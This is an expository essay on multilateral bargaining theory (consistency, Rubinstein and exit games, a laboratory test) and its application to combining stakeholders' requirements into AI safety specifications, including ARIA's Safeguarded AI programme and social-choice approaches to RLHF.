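Treutlein finds Lensberg's condition "very appealing" in a setting where nobody can renegotiate or go to an arbiter. The parties are agents with different values in parts of the universe that can't affect each other. They may still gain by serving each other's values if each takes its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose. Since they can't communicate, they need a compromise that each would find independently, and Treutlein suggests that they are more likely to settle on one that follows from plausible axioms.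 Treutlein presents this as a judgement about psychology, not a theorem. He also finds contraction independence appealing.

Treutlein also shows that the Nash solution can be unstable in this setting, because some of the agents may do better by compromising among themselves. Under certain assumptions, including that outsiders respond in the way that is worst for the group that breaks away, there is always at least one compromise that no group would want to leave, but the Nash solution need not be such a compromise.

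## Negotiation procedures in which parties leave early

Harsanyi defended consistency by appealing to self-interest, but a prediction about selfish parties also depends on who makes offers, who answers them and what delay costs. Game theorists therefore write a negotiation down move by move and work out what selfish parties would do. In the games below, an equilibrium is a plan for each party such that no party could gain by changing its own plan at any point, whatever has happened before. (The technical name is subgame perfect equilibrium.)

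### Two parties

In 1982, Ariel Rubinstein analysed a game in which two parties divide one unit of money. Party 1 proposes a division. If party 2 rejects it, party 2 proposes in the next round, and they alternate until someone accepts. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a gain by a discount factor $\delta$ between 0 and 1.

A responder accepts any share at least as good as waiting a round and proposing. If a proposer keeps $s$, the responder must therefore get $\delta s$. The two shares sum to one, so $s=1/(1+\delta)$. With $\delta=0.9$, the proposer gets 0.526 and the responder 0.474. Rubinstein proved that the game has no other equilibrium. As $\delta$ approaches 1 and delay matters less, both shares approach one half, the Nash solution.

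The limit is the Nash solution for other two-party problems too. Let $a$ be the pair of utilities that party 1 proposes and $b$ the pair that party 2 proposes. Each responder gets just enough to accept, so $a_2=\delta b_2$ and $b_1=\delta a_1$. It follows that

$$a_1a_2=\delta a_1b_2=b_1b_2 .$$

The two proposals are efficient and have the same product of gains, so they lie on opposite sides of the point where the product is largest. Both converge to that point as $\delta$ approaches 1. Kultti and Vartiainen (2007), in *Von Neumann–Morgenstern stable sets, discounting, and Nash bargaining*, credit this result to Ken Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky.

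The result holds only if the parties are equally patient. If party 1's discount factor is 0.9 and party 2's is 0.81, party 2's gains lose value twice as fast, since $0.81=0.9^2$. As the rounds get shorter, the outcome approaches a weighted Nash solution in which party 1 has twice the weight of party 2 and gets two thirds of the money.

### Why unanimity allows almost anything

The obvious extension to three parties keeps the alternating proposals and requires everyone to agree. Party 1 proposes a complete division, and parties 2 and 3 answer in turn. If either rejects it, party 2 proposes in the next round, then party 3, and so on. Avner Shaked showed that if $\delta$ is above one half, every division of the money is an equilibrium outcome. *Fair Division in Unanimity Bargaining with Subjective Claims* (Gantner, Horn and Kerschbamer, 2013) cites this result from a 1986 paper by John Sutton.

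Suppose $\delta=0.9$ and everyone expects party 3 to get everything. If party 1 proposes $(0.4,0.3,0.3)$ instead, party 2 rejects in equilibrium, after which everyone expects party 2 to get the whole unit in the next round. That is worth 0.9 to party 2 now, more than the 0.3 it was offered, so party 1 gains nothing from its proposal. When party 2 then claims the whole unit, the others accept because they expect nothing later either.

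The same threat deters departures from each new expectation. Any proposer who departs from what everyone expects must offer at least one of the two responders no more than half. That responder rejects and is then expected to get everything, which is worth $\delta$ now, so the threshold for the discount factor is one half. With $n$ parties, some responder is offered at most $1/(n-1)$, so for ten parties the threshold is one ninth. With two parties it would be 1, which no discount factor exceeds.

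One remedy is to consider only stationary equilibria, in which a party makes the same proposal whenever it proposes and ignores history when it responds. The three-party game has only one stationary equilibrium, with shares in the proportions $1:\delta:\delta^2$, which approach equal division as $\delta$ approaches 1. For more general problems, Kultti and Vartiainen show that stationary equilibria converge to the Nash solution if the boundary of the feasible set is smooth. In their version, the first party to reject an offer makes the next one.

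Convergence can fail at a kink. Take the workshop (party 3) and its two neighbours, without the separate limit on the workshop's gain:

$$2x_1+x_3\le 3,\qquad 2x_2+x_3\le 3 .$$

Let $u$ be what each neighbour accepts and $w$ what the workshop accepts. The workshop can keep $3-2u$ when it proposes, and a neighbour can keep $(3-w)/2$. So $w=\delta(3-2u)$ and $u=\delta(3-w)/2$, which gives $w=3\delta/(1+\delta)$ and $u=w/2$. As $\delta$ approaches 1, the gains approach $(0.75,\,0.75,\,1.5)$, whereas the Nash solution is $(1,1,1)$. The limit passes the Nash check for every pair, but at a kink those checks don't guarantee the Nash solution for all three parties.

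Restricting attention to stationary equilibria also assumes away Shaked's problem. Selfish parties have no reason to ignore history if everyone else responds to it.

### Krishna and Serrano's exit game

Krishna and Serrano (1996), in *Multilateral Bargaining*, change the procedure instead. A party that accepts its share can take it and leave, even if someone else rejects. With three parties, the game works as follows:

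1. Party 1 proposes a division $(x_1,x_2,x_3)$ of one unit.
2. Party 2 answers, then party 3.
3. If both accept, the game ends. If both reject, party 2 makes a proposal to the other two in the next round.
4. If only one accepts, it leaves with its share. The one that rejected stays with party 1, and they play Rubinstein's game over the remainder, with the rejecting party proposing first.

Suppose party 3 accepts $x_3$. By rejecting, party 2 would become the first proposer in a two-party game over $1-x_3$, and a round later it would get $(1-x_3)/(1+\delta)$. Party 1 therefore offers party 2 exactly what this is worth now, and does the same for party 3:

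$$x_2=\frac{\delta(1-x_3)}{1+\delta},\qquad x_3=\frac{\delta(1-x_2)}{1+\delta}.$$

The solution is

$$x_1=\frac{1}{1+2\delta},\qquad x_2=x_3=\frac{\delta}{1+2\delta}.$$

With $\delta=0.9$ the shares are 0.357, 0.321 and 0.321. If party 3 leaves with 0.321 and party 2 rejects, 0.679 remains. Party 2 would get 0.357 from this remainder in the next round, which is worth 0.321 now, so it gains nothing by rejecting.

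| Discount factor | Exit game | Unanimity, stationary equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500, 0.250, 0.250 | 0.571, 0.286, 0.143 |
| 0.9 | 0.357, 0.321, 0.321 | 0.369, 0.332, 0.299 |
| 0.99 | 0.336, 0.332, 0.332 | 0.337, 0.333, 0.330 |
| Limit at 1 | one third each | one third each |

Krishna and Serrano proved that the exit game has no other equilibrium. Shaked's threats fail because a party that holds out can no longer count on getting everything. If party 3 has left with 0.3, only 0.7 remains, and Rubinstein's game has a single outcome for dividing it.

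That leaves the case in which both responders reject and all three start again. Here is a sketch for equilibria without delay. Let $M$ be the most and $m$ the least that a first proposer can get in any equilibrium. Once party 2 has accepted $x_2$, party 3 settles for the fraction $\delta/(1+\delta)$ of the remainder, so party 1 keeps $(1-x_2)/(1+\delta)$. If both reject, party 2 proposes next, and the prospect is worth between $\delta m$ and $\delta M$ to it. Party 1 never has to offer it more than $\delta M$ and can't win its consent with less than $\delta m$, so

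$$M\le\frac{1-\delta m}{1+\delta},\qquad m\ge\frac{1-\delta M}{1+\delta}.$$

Subtracting gives $M-m\le\frac{\delta}{1+\delta}(M-m)$. The fraction is less than one half, so $M$ and $m$ must both equal $1/(1+2\delta)$. If party 3 would accept even after party 2 had rejected, party 2's alternative is the two-party game, and the earlier equations give the same value. A full proof must also exclude equilibria with delay.

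### How consistency enters

In the exit game's equilibrium, parties 1 and 2 divide their combined share in the proportions $1:\delta$, as they would in a two-party game over the same amount with party 1 proposing first. The same is true of parties 1 and 3. So if one responder leaves with its share, the other has no reason to reopen the division with party 1. Krishna and Serrano say their procedure captures consistency in this sense, and they use consistency to connect the game to the axiomatic theory.

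The stationary equilibrium under unanimity lacks this property when delay reduces payoffs. Suppose $\delta=0.9$ and party 2 leaves with 0.332. Parties 1 and 3 would divide the remaining 0.668 into 0.352 and 0.316 if they bargained alone, but the three-party agreement gives them 0.369 and 0.299.

The link to the Nash solution is easier to see when the parties value money differently. Suppose party 3 is risk averse, with utility $\sqrt{x_3}$, while the others' utilities equal their shares. The same indifference conditions give shares of about 0.43, 0.39 and 0.18 at $\delta=0.9$. As $\delta$ approaches 1, the shares approach 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which maximise $x_1x_2\sqrt{x_3}$. In the limit, party 1 and each responder divide their joint amount according to the two-party Nash solution. Because the boundary is smooth here, these two-party conditions are enough to identify the Nash solution for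 all three.

The exit game also provides the setting that Harsanyi's argument needed. When only two parties remain, they can predict the outcome of their own dispute because Rubinstein's game has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium outcome.

### Other procedures

A procedure in which parties leave only temporarily can also produce a single outcome. The economists Chae and Yang had earlier split the negotiation into a series of two-party negotiations. A party that accepts an offer leaves until the others have settled, and everyone returns if someone rejects an offer.

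In *Multi-Agent Bilateral Bargaining and the Nash Bargaining Solution*, Suh and Wen (2003) split bargaining among $n$ parties into $n-1$ two-party sessions. After each session, one of the two leaves with an agreed share and the other goes on to bargain with the next party. They study two versions that differ in who leaves. Each has a single equilibrium, which converges to the Nash solution.

To give equal shares, the procedure must not fix in advance which party leaves. Suppose parties 1 and 2 bargain first, and party 2 always leaves with some share $s$. If delay reduces the value of an agreement very little, party 1 then gets half of the remaining $1-s$ when it bargains with party 3. The share agreed in the first session therefore maximises the product $s(1-s)/2$, which gives party 2 one half and the others a quarter each. If instead whichever party accepts an offer leaves, parties 1 and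 2 have symmetrical roles. Leaving with $s$ must then be as good as staying for $(1-s)/2$, so $s$ is one third.

Letting parties negotiate only their own shares doesn't solve the problem if they can't leave early. In *An n-person Rubinstein bargaining game* (Torstensson, 2005), parties demand shares for themselves instead of proposing complete divisions, but one refusal still cancels the whole agreement, and most divisions remain equilibrium outcomes. According to Gantner and colleagues, with three parties and $\delta$ above one half, the only divisions excluded are those that give party 3 more than the fraction $\delta$.

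However, leaving early can be optional. *Multilateral bargaining: conditional and unconditional offers* (2003) shows that the equilibrium is unique if the first proposer can choose between offers that depend on everyone's agreement and offers that don't.

Changing who loses from delay also helps. Driesen (2021), in *A Bargaining Game with Proposers in the Hot Seat*, assumes that a rejection hurts only the party whose offer was rejected. There are still many equilibria, but each party's expected payoff is the same in all of them, and responders do better than proposers.

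### Where the exit games do not apply

Krishna and Serrano's result requires a surplus that exists before everyone has agreed. They claimed that their analysis also covers a surplus that arises only after everyone agrees, but Maurya, in *A Comment on "Multilateral Bargaining"*, shows that it doesn't. One of Maurya's examples is land assembly, where a developer needs every plot before building. An owner who accepts early can't leave with a share of a profit that nobody has made yet. Lensberg's joint venture has the same structure, because the firms can carry it out only if they all agree on the shares. So the exit game doesn't provide a self-interested foundation for consistency in the example that motivated pure bargaining.

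The parties must also be able to see each other's offers. *Multilateral Negotiations with Private Side-Deals* (Baliga and Serrano, 2001) allows exit but tells each responder only its own share, and there are again multiple equilibria. A party deciding whether to hold out then doesn't know how much will remain after the others leave. *Multilateral bargaining with imperfect information* (Baliga and Serrano, 1995) found that when parties see only their own shares, there is a single outcome if they are impatient and a large number if they are patient. Secrecy therefore causes the most difficulty as delay becomes costless, which is the limit that should lead to the Nash solution. All the calculations above also assume that everyone knows everyone else's utilities and discount factors.

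The exit games also leave out what groups could achieve by themselves. Okada's *The Nash Bargaining Solution in General n-Person Cooperative Games* studies a game in which a randomly chosen party proposes a group and a joint plan for its members. A stationary equilibrium in which everyone always cooperates on the Nash solution exists only if no group would do better by breaking away, assuming the parties outside it then reach the Nash solution among themselves. The earlier example, in which three parties share six units but parties 1 and 2 can make five alone, fails this condition because those two would do better by breaking away.

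Finally, if a party leaves with money, its gain must not depend on what the others do next. For example, neighbour 2 might leave the talks with the workshop, expecting a gain of 1. If the other two then bargain without protecting that gain, the extra noise reduces it to 0.75.

### A laboratory test

Gantner and colleagues tested the exit game, the unanimity game and Torstensson's version with 612 students at the University of Innsbruck. The students first took a general knowledge quiz and earned two, three or four points depending on their rank. Groups of three then divided a sum that depended on all three contributions, with a discount factor of 0.9. The exit game had 72 groups, 24 for each size of the sum.

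The table gives average payoffs in the exit game, in the order the parties moved. The last column gives the average judgement of outsiders who knew only the contributions.

| Sum | Contributions | Predicted payoffs | Actual payoffs | Fair according to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2, 3, 2 | 8.57, 7.71, 7.71 | 7.15, 8.68, 7.53 | 7.26, 9.48, 7.26 |
| 36 | 3, 2, 4 | 12.86, 11.57, 11.57 | 10.70, 9.06, 13.90 | 11.93, 9.35, 14.72 |
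| 60 | 4, 4, 3 | 21.43, 19.28, 19.28 | 19.42, 20.65, 18.03 | 21.42, 21.62, 16.96 |

The students clearly took into account who had earned the money, which the prediction leaves out. Larger contributors got more, though less than in proportion to their contributions. Unequal contributions can't explain everything. When the sum was 60, the first two movers had contributed the same amount, but the first got significantly less than the second, although theory predicts an advantage for the first. Gantner and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that the proposer stay until everyone agrees. Someone left early in 30 per cent of the games with the smallest sum, 54 per cent with the middle one and 42 per cent with the largest.

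Divisions in the unanimity game came closest to what participants and outsiders considered fair, although theory allows any division at this discount factor. The order of moves had no significant effect in this game, and over 88 per cent of games ended by the second round under all three procedures. The published version, *Fair and efficient division through unanimity bargaining when claims are subjective* (2016), also reports that unanimity was no less efficient than the other procedures. A shared sense of fairness seems to have led the parties to one of the many divisions the theory allows.

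This experiment compared the fairness of procedures. A test of consistency would have to compare how two people divide the remainder after a third has left with how they would have divided it in the three-party agreement. Preferably, nobody in the test would have a stronger claim than anyone else.

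## Writing a multi-stakeholder AI specification as a bargaining problem

An engineer who merges many people's requirements into one AI specification can apply a bargaining rule without predicting how those people would negotiate. The engineer can compute the rule's outcome directly from what the system could do and how much each person values each option. The guaranteed-safe AI framework supplies much of that information.

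### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of safety-critical AI should provide quantitative guarantees as well as test results. Its approach has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs change its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier is an algorithm that checks the system against the specification and produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of failure. For a machine that synthesises DNA, the world model would relate molecular structures to disease, and the specification would require the machine to reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen.

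A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action, depending on everything the system has observed and done so far. The world model $m$ gives, for each state and action, a probability distribution over what happens next, or a set of distributions if the modellers are unsure of the probabilities. The specification is a function $\psi(\pi,m)$ with values between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. The system is guaranteed safe if the result lies in a permissible range, for instance if the probability of harm is below an agreed limit. The guarantee holds only relative to the world model, so it doesn't cover effects that the model leaves out.

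The definition also requires the specification to encode society's risk criteria, ideally chosen by collective deliberation, but it leaves open how to combine criteria that conflict. In one example, a self-driving car follows a "rulebook", a set of rules ranked by priority. Ranking stakeholders this way could leave the lowest-ranked one with nothing, as under the earlier rule that ranks people by number.

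### ARIA's interest in bargaining solutions

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of research, backs this approach with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, whose first director was Dalrymple. An early funding call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI TA1.1 Theory Call for proposals* (2024), envisages many stakeholders deliberating about the specification and continuing to adjust it as their needs change.

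In an October 2024 funding call, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), ARIA asked which social choice mechanisms or "quantitative bargaining solutions" could best handle irreconcilable differences in goals, risk tolerances and preferences. It suggested two technical routes. The first is to merge the stakeholders' specifications into a single score for everything the system does over time. The second is to explore the efficient policies with multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains a system on several rewards at once, and then find, in a reasonable number of iterations, a policy that implements the bargaining solution. The call offered £3.4 million for up to six teams. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, later announced that all six places had gone to teams from economics, law, policy, the social sciences and philosophy.

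Other researchers have looked more to voting. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, study how to choose one policy for people with different reward functions. Voting rules usually count candidates, but there are infinitely many policies, so the paper measures volumes in the space of policies. This makes it possible to apply methods such as approval voting. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes disagreement about how AI should behave as fundamentally unsolvable, but describes procedures that people accept as promising. It proposes combining social choice theory with multi-objective techniques. An ARIA-funded project, *Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems*, supported *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), which takes a social choice approach to collective consent.

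The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that frontier models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon have many of the capabilities that ARIA had planned to pay a specialist team to develop. ARIA cancelled that £18 million strand and expanded its work on tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Nora Ammann then succeeded Dalrymple, who remains as technical adviser. Her revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), gives a second reason for the change, which is that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" had become less likely.

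The programme runs until the end of 2027, and its applications now focus on cybersecurity. ARIA's current *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects that share £22 million. The revised thesis still lists bargaining solutions as a research interest, particularly when information about people's preferences is partial or uncertain. But proving that software is secure rarely requires a compromise between stakeholders, so the new projects probably won't show which bargaining rule works best.

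### The translation step by step

Neither the framework nor ARIA's calls choose a rule. To apply one, an engineer has to turn the specification problem into a feasible set and a disagreement point:

1. List the stakeholders. They are the parties, and each needs a utility function over the outcomes that the world model describes.
2. Use the world model to compute the expected utility of each policy for each stakeholder. Every policy becomes a vector with one entry per stakeholder.
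3. Remove the policies that the verifier can't certify as safe.
4. Use the world model again to estimate what happens if nobody deploys the system. This is the disagreement point. Subtract each stakeholder's utility there, so that the remaining numbers are gains.
5. Add randomised policies, which serve as lotteries, and every outcome that the stakeholders could reach by discarding gains.
6. Apply the rule, and write a specification that the chosen policy satisfies.

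The translation also assumes pure bargaining, so no group of stakeholders can deploy a system of its own if the others refuse.

The third step makes the feasible set depend on the state of verification technology. A policy that would benefit everyone is outside the set if the verifier can't certify it.

The framework already allows randomised policies, because its policies assign probabilities to actions. A single policy can also produce the same behaviour as choosing one of several policies at random at the start and then following it, because it can adjust its probabilities based on its past actions and observations.

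If the world model contains several probability distributions, a policy has a range of expected gains for each stakeholder. A cautious engineer could use the lowest. A lottery over two policies is then worth at least the average of the two, because the distribution worst for one policy may not be worst for the other. So with free disposal, the feasible set is still convex.

### Three policies for an electricity grid

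Suppose an AI system is to balance an electricity grid for a city, a group of factories and a group of wind farms. The verifier has certified three policies, with the following gains over not deploying the system:

| Policy | City | Factories | Wind farms | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 2 | 32 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 2 | 32 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 5 | 20 |

Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the probabilities of the three policies, which sum to 1. The expected gains are

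$$x_1=2+6a,\qquad x_2=2+6b,\qquad x_3=2+3c .$$

All three policies satisfy $x_1+x_2+2x_3=14$, so every mixture of them does too. The boundary is flat in the same way as in the earlier resource problem, so the Nash solution again makes $x_1$, $x_2$ and $2x_3$ equal. Each is $\tfrac{14}{3}$, which gives gains of about $(4.67,\,4.67,\,2.33)$. The mixture has probabilities $a=b=\tfrac49$ and $c=\tfrac19$, and the product of the gains is about 50.8, well above that of any single policy.

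The engineer can write this result as a specification by dividing the product of a policy's gains by its largest feasible value:

$$\psi(\pi,m)=\frac{x_1x_2x_3}{50.8}.$$

The Nash policy scores 1 and every other outcome scores less. Dalrymple and colleagues require specifications to be bounded so that a system can satisfy one completely, which reduces the pressure to keep optimising. Maximising the sum of the logarithms of the parties' gains would select the same policy, but that sum has no lower bound as any party's gain approaches zero.

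To certify that no policy does better, the verifier only needs to prove that $x_1+x_2+2x_3$ is at most 14 for every certified policy. This is the earlier test for a Nash solution, written in this example's units. It turns the check into a problem with a single weighted reward, so the verifier doesn't have to search through all products.

### Holding one stakeholder's gain as a constraint

To test consistency here, the engineer holds the wind farms at their agreed gain and solves the problem again for the city and the factories. The system doesn't hand anything over, and the wind farms don't leave. They remain connected to the grid, and the new policy still affects them. The reduced problem is a constrained optimisation:

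$$\max\ (2+6a)(2+6b)\quad\text{subject to}\quad a+b+c=1,\quad 2+3c\ge\tfrac73 .$$

The constraint requires $c$ to be at least $\tfrac19$. A larger $c$ would take probability away from A and B, the policies that help the city and the factories, so $c$ is exactly $\tfrac19$. The other $\tfrac89$ is split equally between A and B, because the product is largest when the two gains are equal. This gives the original policy, as does holding the city at 4.67 and solving for the other two.

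The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule fails here too. It picks about $(4.31,\,4.31,\,2.69)$, but if the engineer fixes the city's gain at 4.31 and runs the optimisation again, the factories' gain falls to about 4.12 and the wind farms' gain rises to about 2.79.

### Choosing the disagreement point

"No deployment" can mean that nobody balances the grid, that human operators still do, or that an older system stays in place. These alternatives may be worth different amounts to different stakeholders. Suppose the city would keep an older controller that is worth 2 to it, while the others would still get nothing. The Nash solution then maximises $(x_1-2)x_2x_3$. The table shows this case and the case where the wind farms have the fallback instead, with utilities on the original scale.

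| Utilities without deployment | Probabilities of A, B and C | Expected utilities |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 4/9, 4/9, 1/9 | (4.67, 4.67, 2.33) |
| (2, 0, 0) | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | (6, 4, 2) |
| (0, 0, 2) | 2/9, 2/9, 5/9 | (3.33, 3.33, 3.67) |

The city's fallback is enough to remove policy C from the mixture. Each stakeholder would benefit from persuading the engineer that it could manage well without the system, so estimates of what happens without deployment need as much scrutiny as the policies.

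Safety specifications in this framework can use a similar baseline for another purpose. Ammann's example is a limit on the probability of harm relative to a "do-nothing counterfactual". Dalrymple and colleagues suggest defining harm with a default utility, so that an event harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than the default and an alternative would have led to a better one. Such a default can serve as a floor that restricts the choice of policy, as the threats do in Ray and Vohra's model. If the city's 2 were only a floor, it would change nothing, since the Nash solution already gives the city 4.67.

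The disagreement point also matters when stakeholders revise a specification, as ARIA wants them to be able to do. Suppose the verifier could at first certify only A and B. The Nash solution then mixes them equally and gives $(5,5,2)$. Later the verifier certifies C as well. If the disagreement point is still no deployment, the new solution is $(4.67,\,4.67,\,2.33)$, so the city and the factories each lose a third of a unit as a result of better verification. If the disagreement point is the version already in use, the policy stays at $(5,5,2)$, because the wind farms can't gain unless someone else loses.

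### Ruling out randomised policies

People may object to an electricity grid whose priorities depend on chance. If the engineer can use only A, B or C, without randomizing among them, the feasible set is no longer convex. A and B tie for the largest product, 32, and differ only in whether the city or the factories get 8. A rule that has to pick one outcome can't choose between A and B without favouring either the city or the factories by name.

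Anonymity and efficiency would instead require policy C, the only efficient policy that treats the city and the factories alike. But C has the smallest Nash product, 20. So maximizing the Nash product and anonymity, which are compatible on convex problems, conflict here, and Lensberg's theorem doesn't apply.

A schedule might avoid the difficulty. The system could follow A for four days out of nine, B for four and C for one. This gives the same average gains as the lottery if gains add up over time and switching doesn't reduce them. A schedule wouldn't work for a decision the system makes only once, such as where to build a power line.

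Even if randomisation is acceptable, the feasible set may depend on whether the engineer applies the verifier to individual policies or to lotteries over them. Suppose the specification allows a 1% probability of a blackout, and two policies have probabilities of 0% and 2%. An equal lottery over them has a 1% probability and passes. If each policy has to pass before it can enter a lottery, the riskier one is excluded, and the feasible set may be smaller.

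### Requirements that a policy passes or fails

Stakeholders often state requirements as thresholds. Suppose the city and the factories each require a gain of at least 5, and the wind farms at least 3, under whichever policy the engineer draws. Policy A then satisfies only the city, B only the factories and C only the wind farms. If meeting a requirement counts as 1 and missing it as 0, the policies give $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$.

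A stakeholder's expected utility is now the probability that the policy meets its requirement, much like the lottery tickets in Roth and Malouf's experiments. The Nash solution gives each policy a probability of one third. On the original scale, the expected gains are $(4,4,3)$, so the wind farms do better than before. Their 5 under C now counts as much as the city's 8 under A, because only whether a policy passes the threshold matters.

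If everyone's threshold were 2, all three policies would satisfy everyone, and the rule would give no basis for choosing among them, although they differ greatly in what they give each stakeholder. A threshold can also be too weak or too strong depending on whether it applies to the average or to each draw. The wind farms' 2.33 is an average, and none of the three policies gives them exactly that amount. If they had to receive at least 2.33 under whichever policy the engineer draws, only C would qualify, and the gains would be $(2,2,5)$.

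A lottery that leaves each requirement unmet two times out of three may be a tolerable way to share benefits, but not to enforce a limit on blackouts. Such limits belong in the verifier's test, where they restrict the feasible set for everyone. The bargaining rule then divides the remaining gains.

The engineer therefore has to decide which requirements are open to compromise. Suppose the wind farms persuade the engineer to treat an expected gain of at least 3.5 as a safety requirement. Policy C must then have a probability of at least one half, and the Nash solution gives everyone 3.5. The wind farms have gained 1.17, and the other two parties have lost. A floor of 2.33 or less would have had no effect, by contraction independence.

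## Whether consistency suits the merging of AI specifications

Consistency matters when people settle some requirements before others, audit one part of a specification, or divide the drafting among teams. A designer who solves for all the stakeholders at once and never revises the result has little use for it. No published study appears to have applied Lensberg's condition to an AI specification, so the arguments for and against doing so are inferences from the theory. However, alignment researchers do use the Nash product, and some accept a condition close to consistency.

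### How alignment researchers combine preferences

Most of this research concerns language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If people disagree, the reward model has to combine their views. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that under ideal conditions the usual reward model ranks responses by the Borda rule, which scores a response by how often people prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. Few developers chose that rule deliberately, and Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, want developers to choose the rule openly. One of their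 proposals is to predict each person's rating of a response and combine the ratings with an explicit welfare function.

The Nash product is one candidate for that function. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) lists welfare and bargaining objectives among the main approaches to conflicting preferences. Papers that use the Nash solution tend to justify it by Nash's original conditions, including contraction independence. *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (2022) does this for a network that learns several tasks at once, with the tasks as the parties, and *S2T-RLHF* (2026) does it for language models.

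The terminology can mislead. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) uses "consistency with NBS" to mean only that AI negotiators' proposals should match the Nash bargaining solution. "Nash learning from human feedback" treats comparisons between responses as a game between two policies and doesn't involve bargaining.

The condition closest to Lensberg's is separability. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) lists it, as "Independence of Unconcerned Agents", among six conditions for combining rewards. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) also derive the power functions and the logarithm from six conditions. Requiring scale invariance again narrows these to the Nash product.

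A designer who picks the best outcome under a separable ranking is also committed to consistency, at least when the ranking has a single best outcome. This is because stakeholders whose gains are fixed can't affect how the remaining options rank.

A Nash-like compromise can also arise without anyone choosing it. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) studies models that developers retrain on generated data selected by groups with different preferences. When the groups favour clearly different outputs, the model converges to the mixture that maximises a weighted Nash product, so a group with weight $q$ gets a share $q$ of the output. In simulations with distances of 1, 2, 3 and 5 between the groups' favourites, the model matched this mixture exactly only at a distance of 5.

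### Experiments with the Nash product

Zhong and colleagues learn a separate reward function for each party before choosing one policy for everyone. To show why, they use an example with three responses, which have rewards of 1, ½ and 0 for half the population and 0, ½ and 1 for the other half. If the developer pools the comparisons, every pair of responses ties, and the reward model can't identify the middle response as a compromise. With separate rewards, the middle response has a Nash product of ¼, while the other two have a Nash product of zero.

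Their simulation had 24 parties in three clusters with different preferences. A policy chose one of nine actions in each of three situations, so there were 729 deterministic policies. Each party supplied at least $n$ comparisons, with $n$ between 150 and 3,000, and half the parties supplied twice as many as the rest. Over 100 repetitions at each value of $n$, the method came closer to the best possible Nash product than any of three alternatives. Two of the alternatives pooled the parties' data, and they still fell short of the best possible product when given more data. The method also produced higher average welfare than pooling did, and higher welfare for the worst-off party.

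These results support keeping track of who wants what. They don't show that the Nash product is a better criterion than others, because the alternatives differed in how they learned the rewards.

Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, compare criteria for having a language model write a statement for a group with conflicting opinions. A participant's utility from a statement is the probability that a model representing that participant would write it. Their method chooses the lottery over complete statements that maximises the product of the participants' expected utilities.

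The test used a small tree with three options at each of four steps, which gives 81 possible statements. Each group could control a share of the total probability equal to its share of the participants, and spread it over statements as it liked. A third of the participants, for example, could control a third of the probability. No group could do better this way than under the Nash lottery, however polarised the participants were. As polarisation rose, groups could do much better this way than under the statement with the highest total utility.

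Theory already guaranteed the result for the Nash lottery, and this guarantee differs from Lensberg's. Blair and Larson give each group a proportional share of the probability, whereas in pure bargaining a group that breaks away gets nothing. Their measure of utility is also uncertain. In data from 42 people who had rated statements about abortion, they describe the correlation between the model's probabilities and the ratings as "still somewhat low".

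### Settling some requirements first

Suppose the designer of the electricity grid system settles with one stakeholder, holds its gain fixed and optimises for the other two. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, settling with the city first helped the wind farms and hurt the factories, so the wind farms would want the city's terms settled early and the factories would resist. Under the Nash solution, nobody's gain depends on whose terms the designer fixes first, provided that each stakeholder settles for its gain in the full solution. This is the best argument for consistency in a long drafting process, because one stakeholder has to settle first.

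Consistency covers re-optimisation only while the feasible set stays the same. If the verifier certifies a new policy, the designer can apply the earlier weighted-sum test to it. The agreement stands if the stakeholders' gains under the new policy, each divided by that stakeholder's agreed gain, add up to no more than the number of stakeholders.

The agreed gains on the grid are $(\tfrac{14}{3},\tfrac{14}{3},\tfrac73)$. A new policy with gains $(7,4,1)$ scores

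$$\frac{7}{14/3}+\frac{4}{14/3}+\frac{1}{7/3}\approx 2.79,$$

which is below 3. A lottery's score is the average of its policies' scores, so no lottery that includes the new policy can exceed 3 either, and nothing needs to change. A policy with gains $(7,3,3)$ scores 3.43. Mixing a little of it into the current policy would raise the product, so the designer has to reopen the agreement.

### Auditing one part

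An auditor can re-solve the problem for a few stakeholders while holding everyone else's gains at the agreed levels. The Nash solution always passes this test, so if the answer differs from the specification, the specification isn't the Nash solution, but a match is much weaker evidence that it is.

Suppose the verifier has certified two policies for four stakeholders. Policy A gives stakeholders 1 and 2 a gain of 1 each and the others nothing. Policy B does the reverse. If the system follows A with probability $p$, the product of the gains is $p^2(1-p)^2$, which is largest at $p=\tfrac12$. But every value of $p$ from $\tfrac13$ to $\tfrac23$ passes the audit for every pair and every group of three. If an auditor fixes the gains of stakeholders 2 and 4, $p$ can't change, so stakeholders 1 and 3 have nothing to renegotiate. If only stakeholder 4's gain is fixed, $p$ can't rise, and lowering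 it would reduce the product for the other three.

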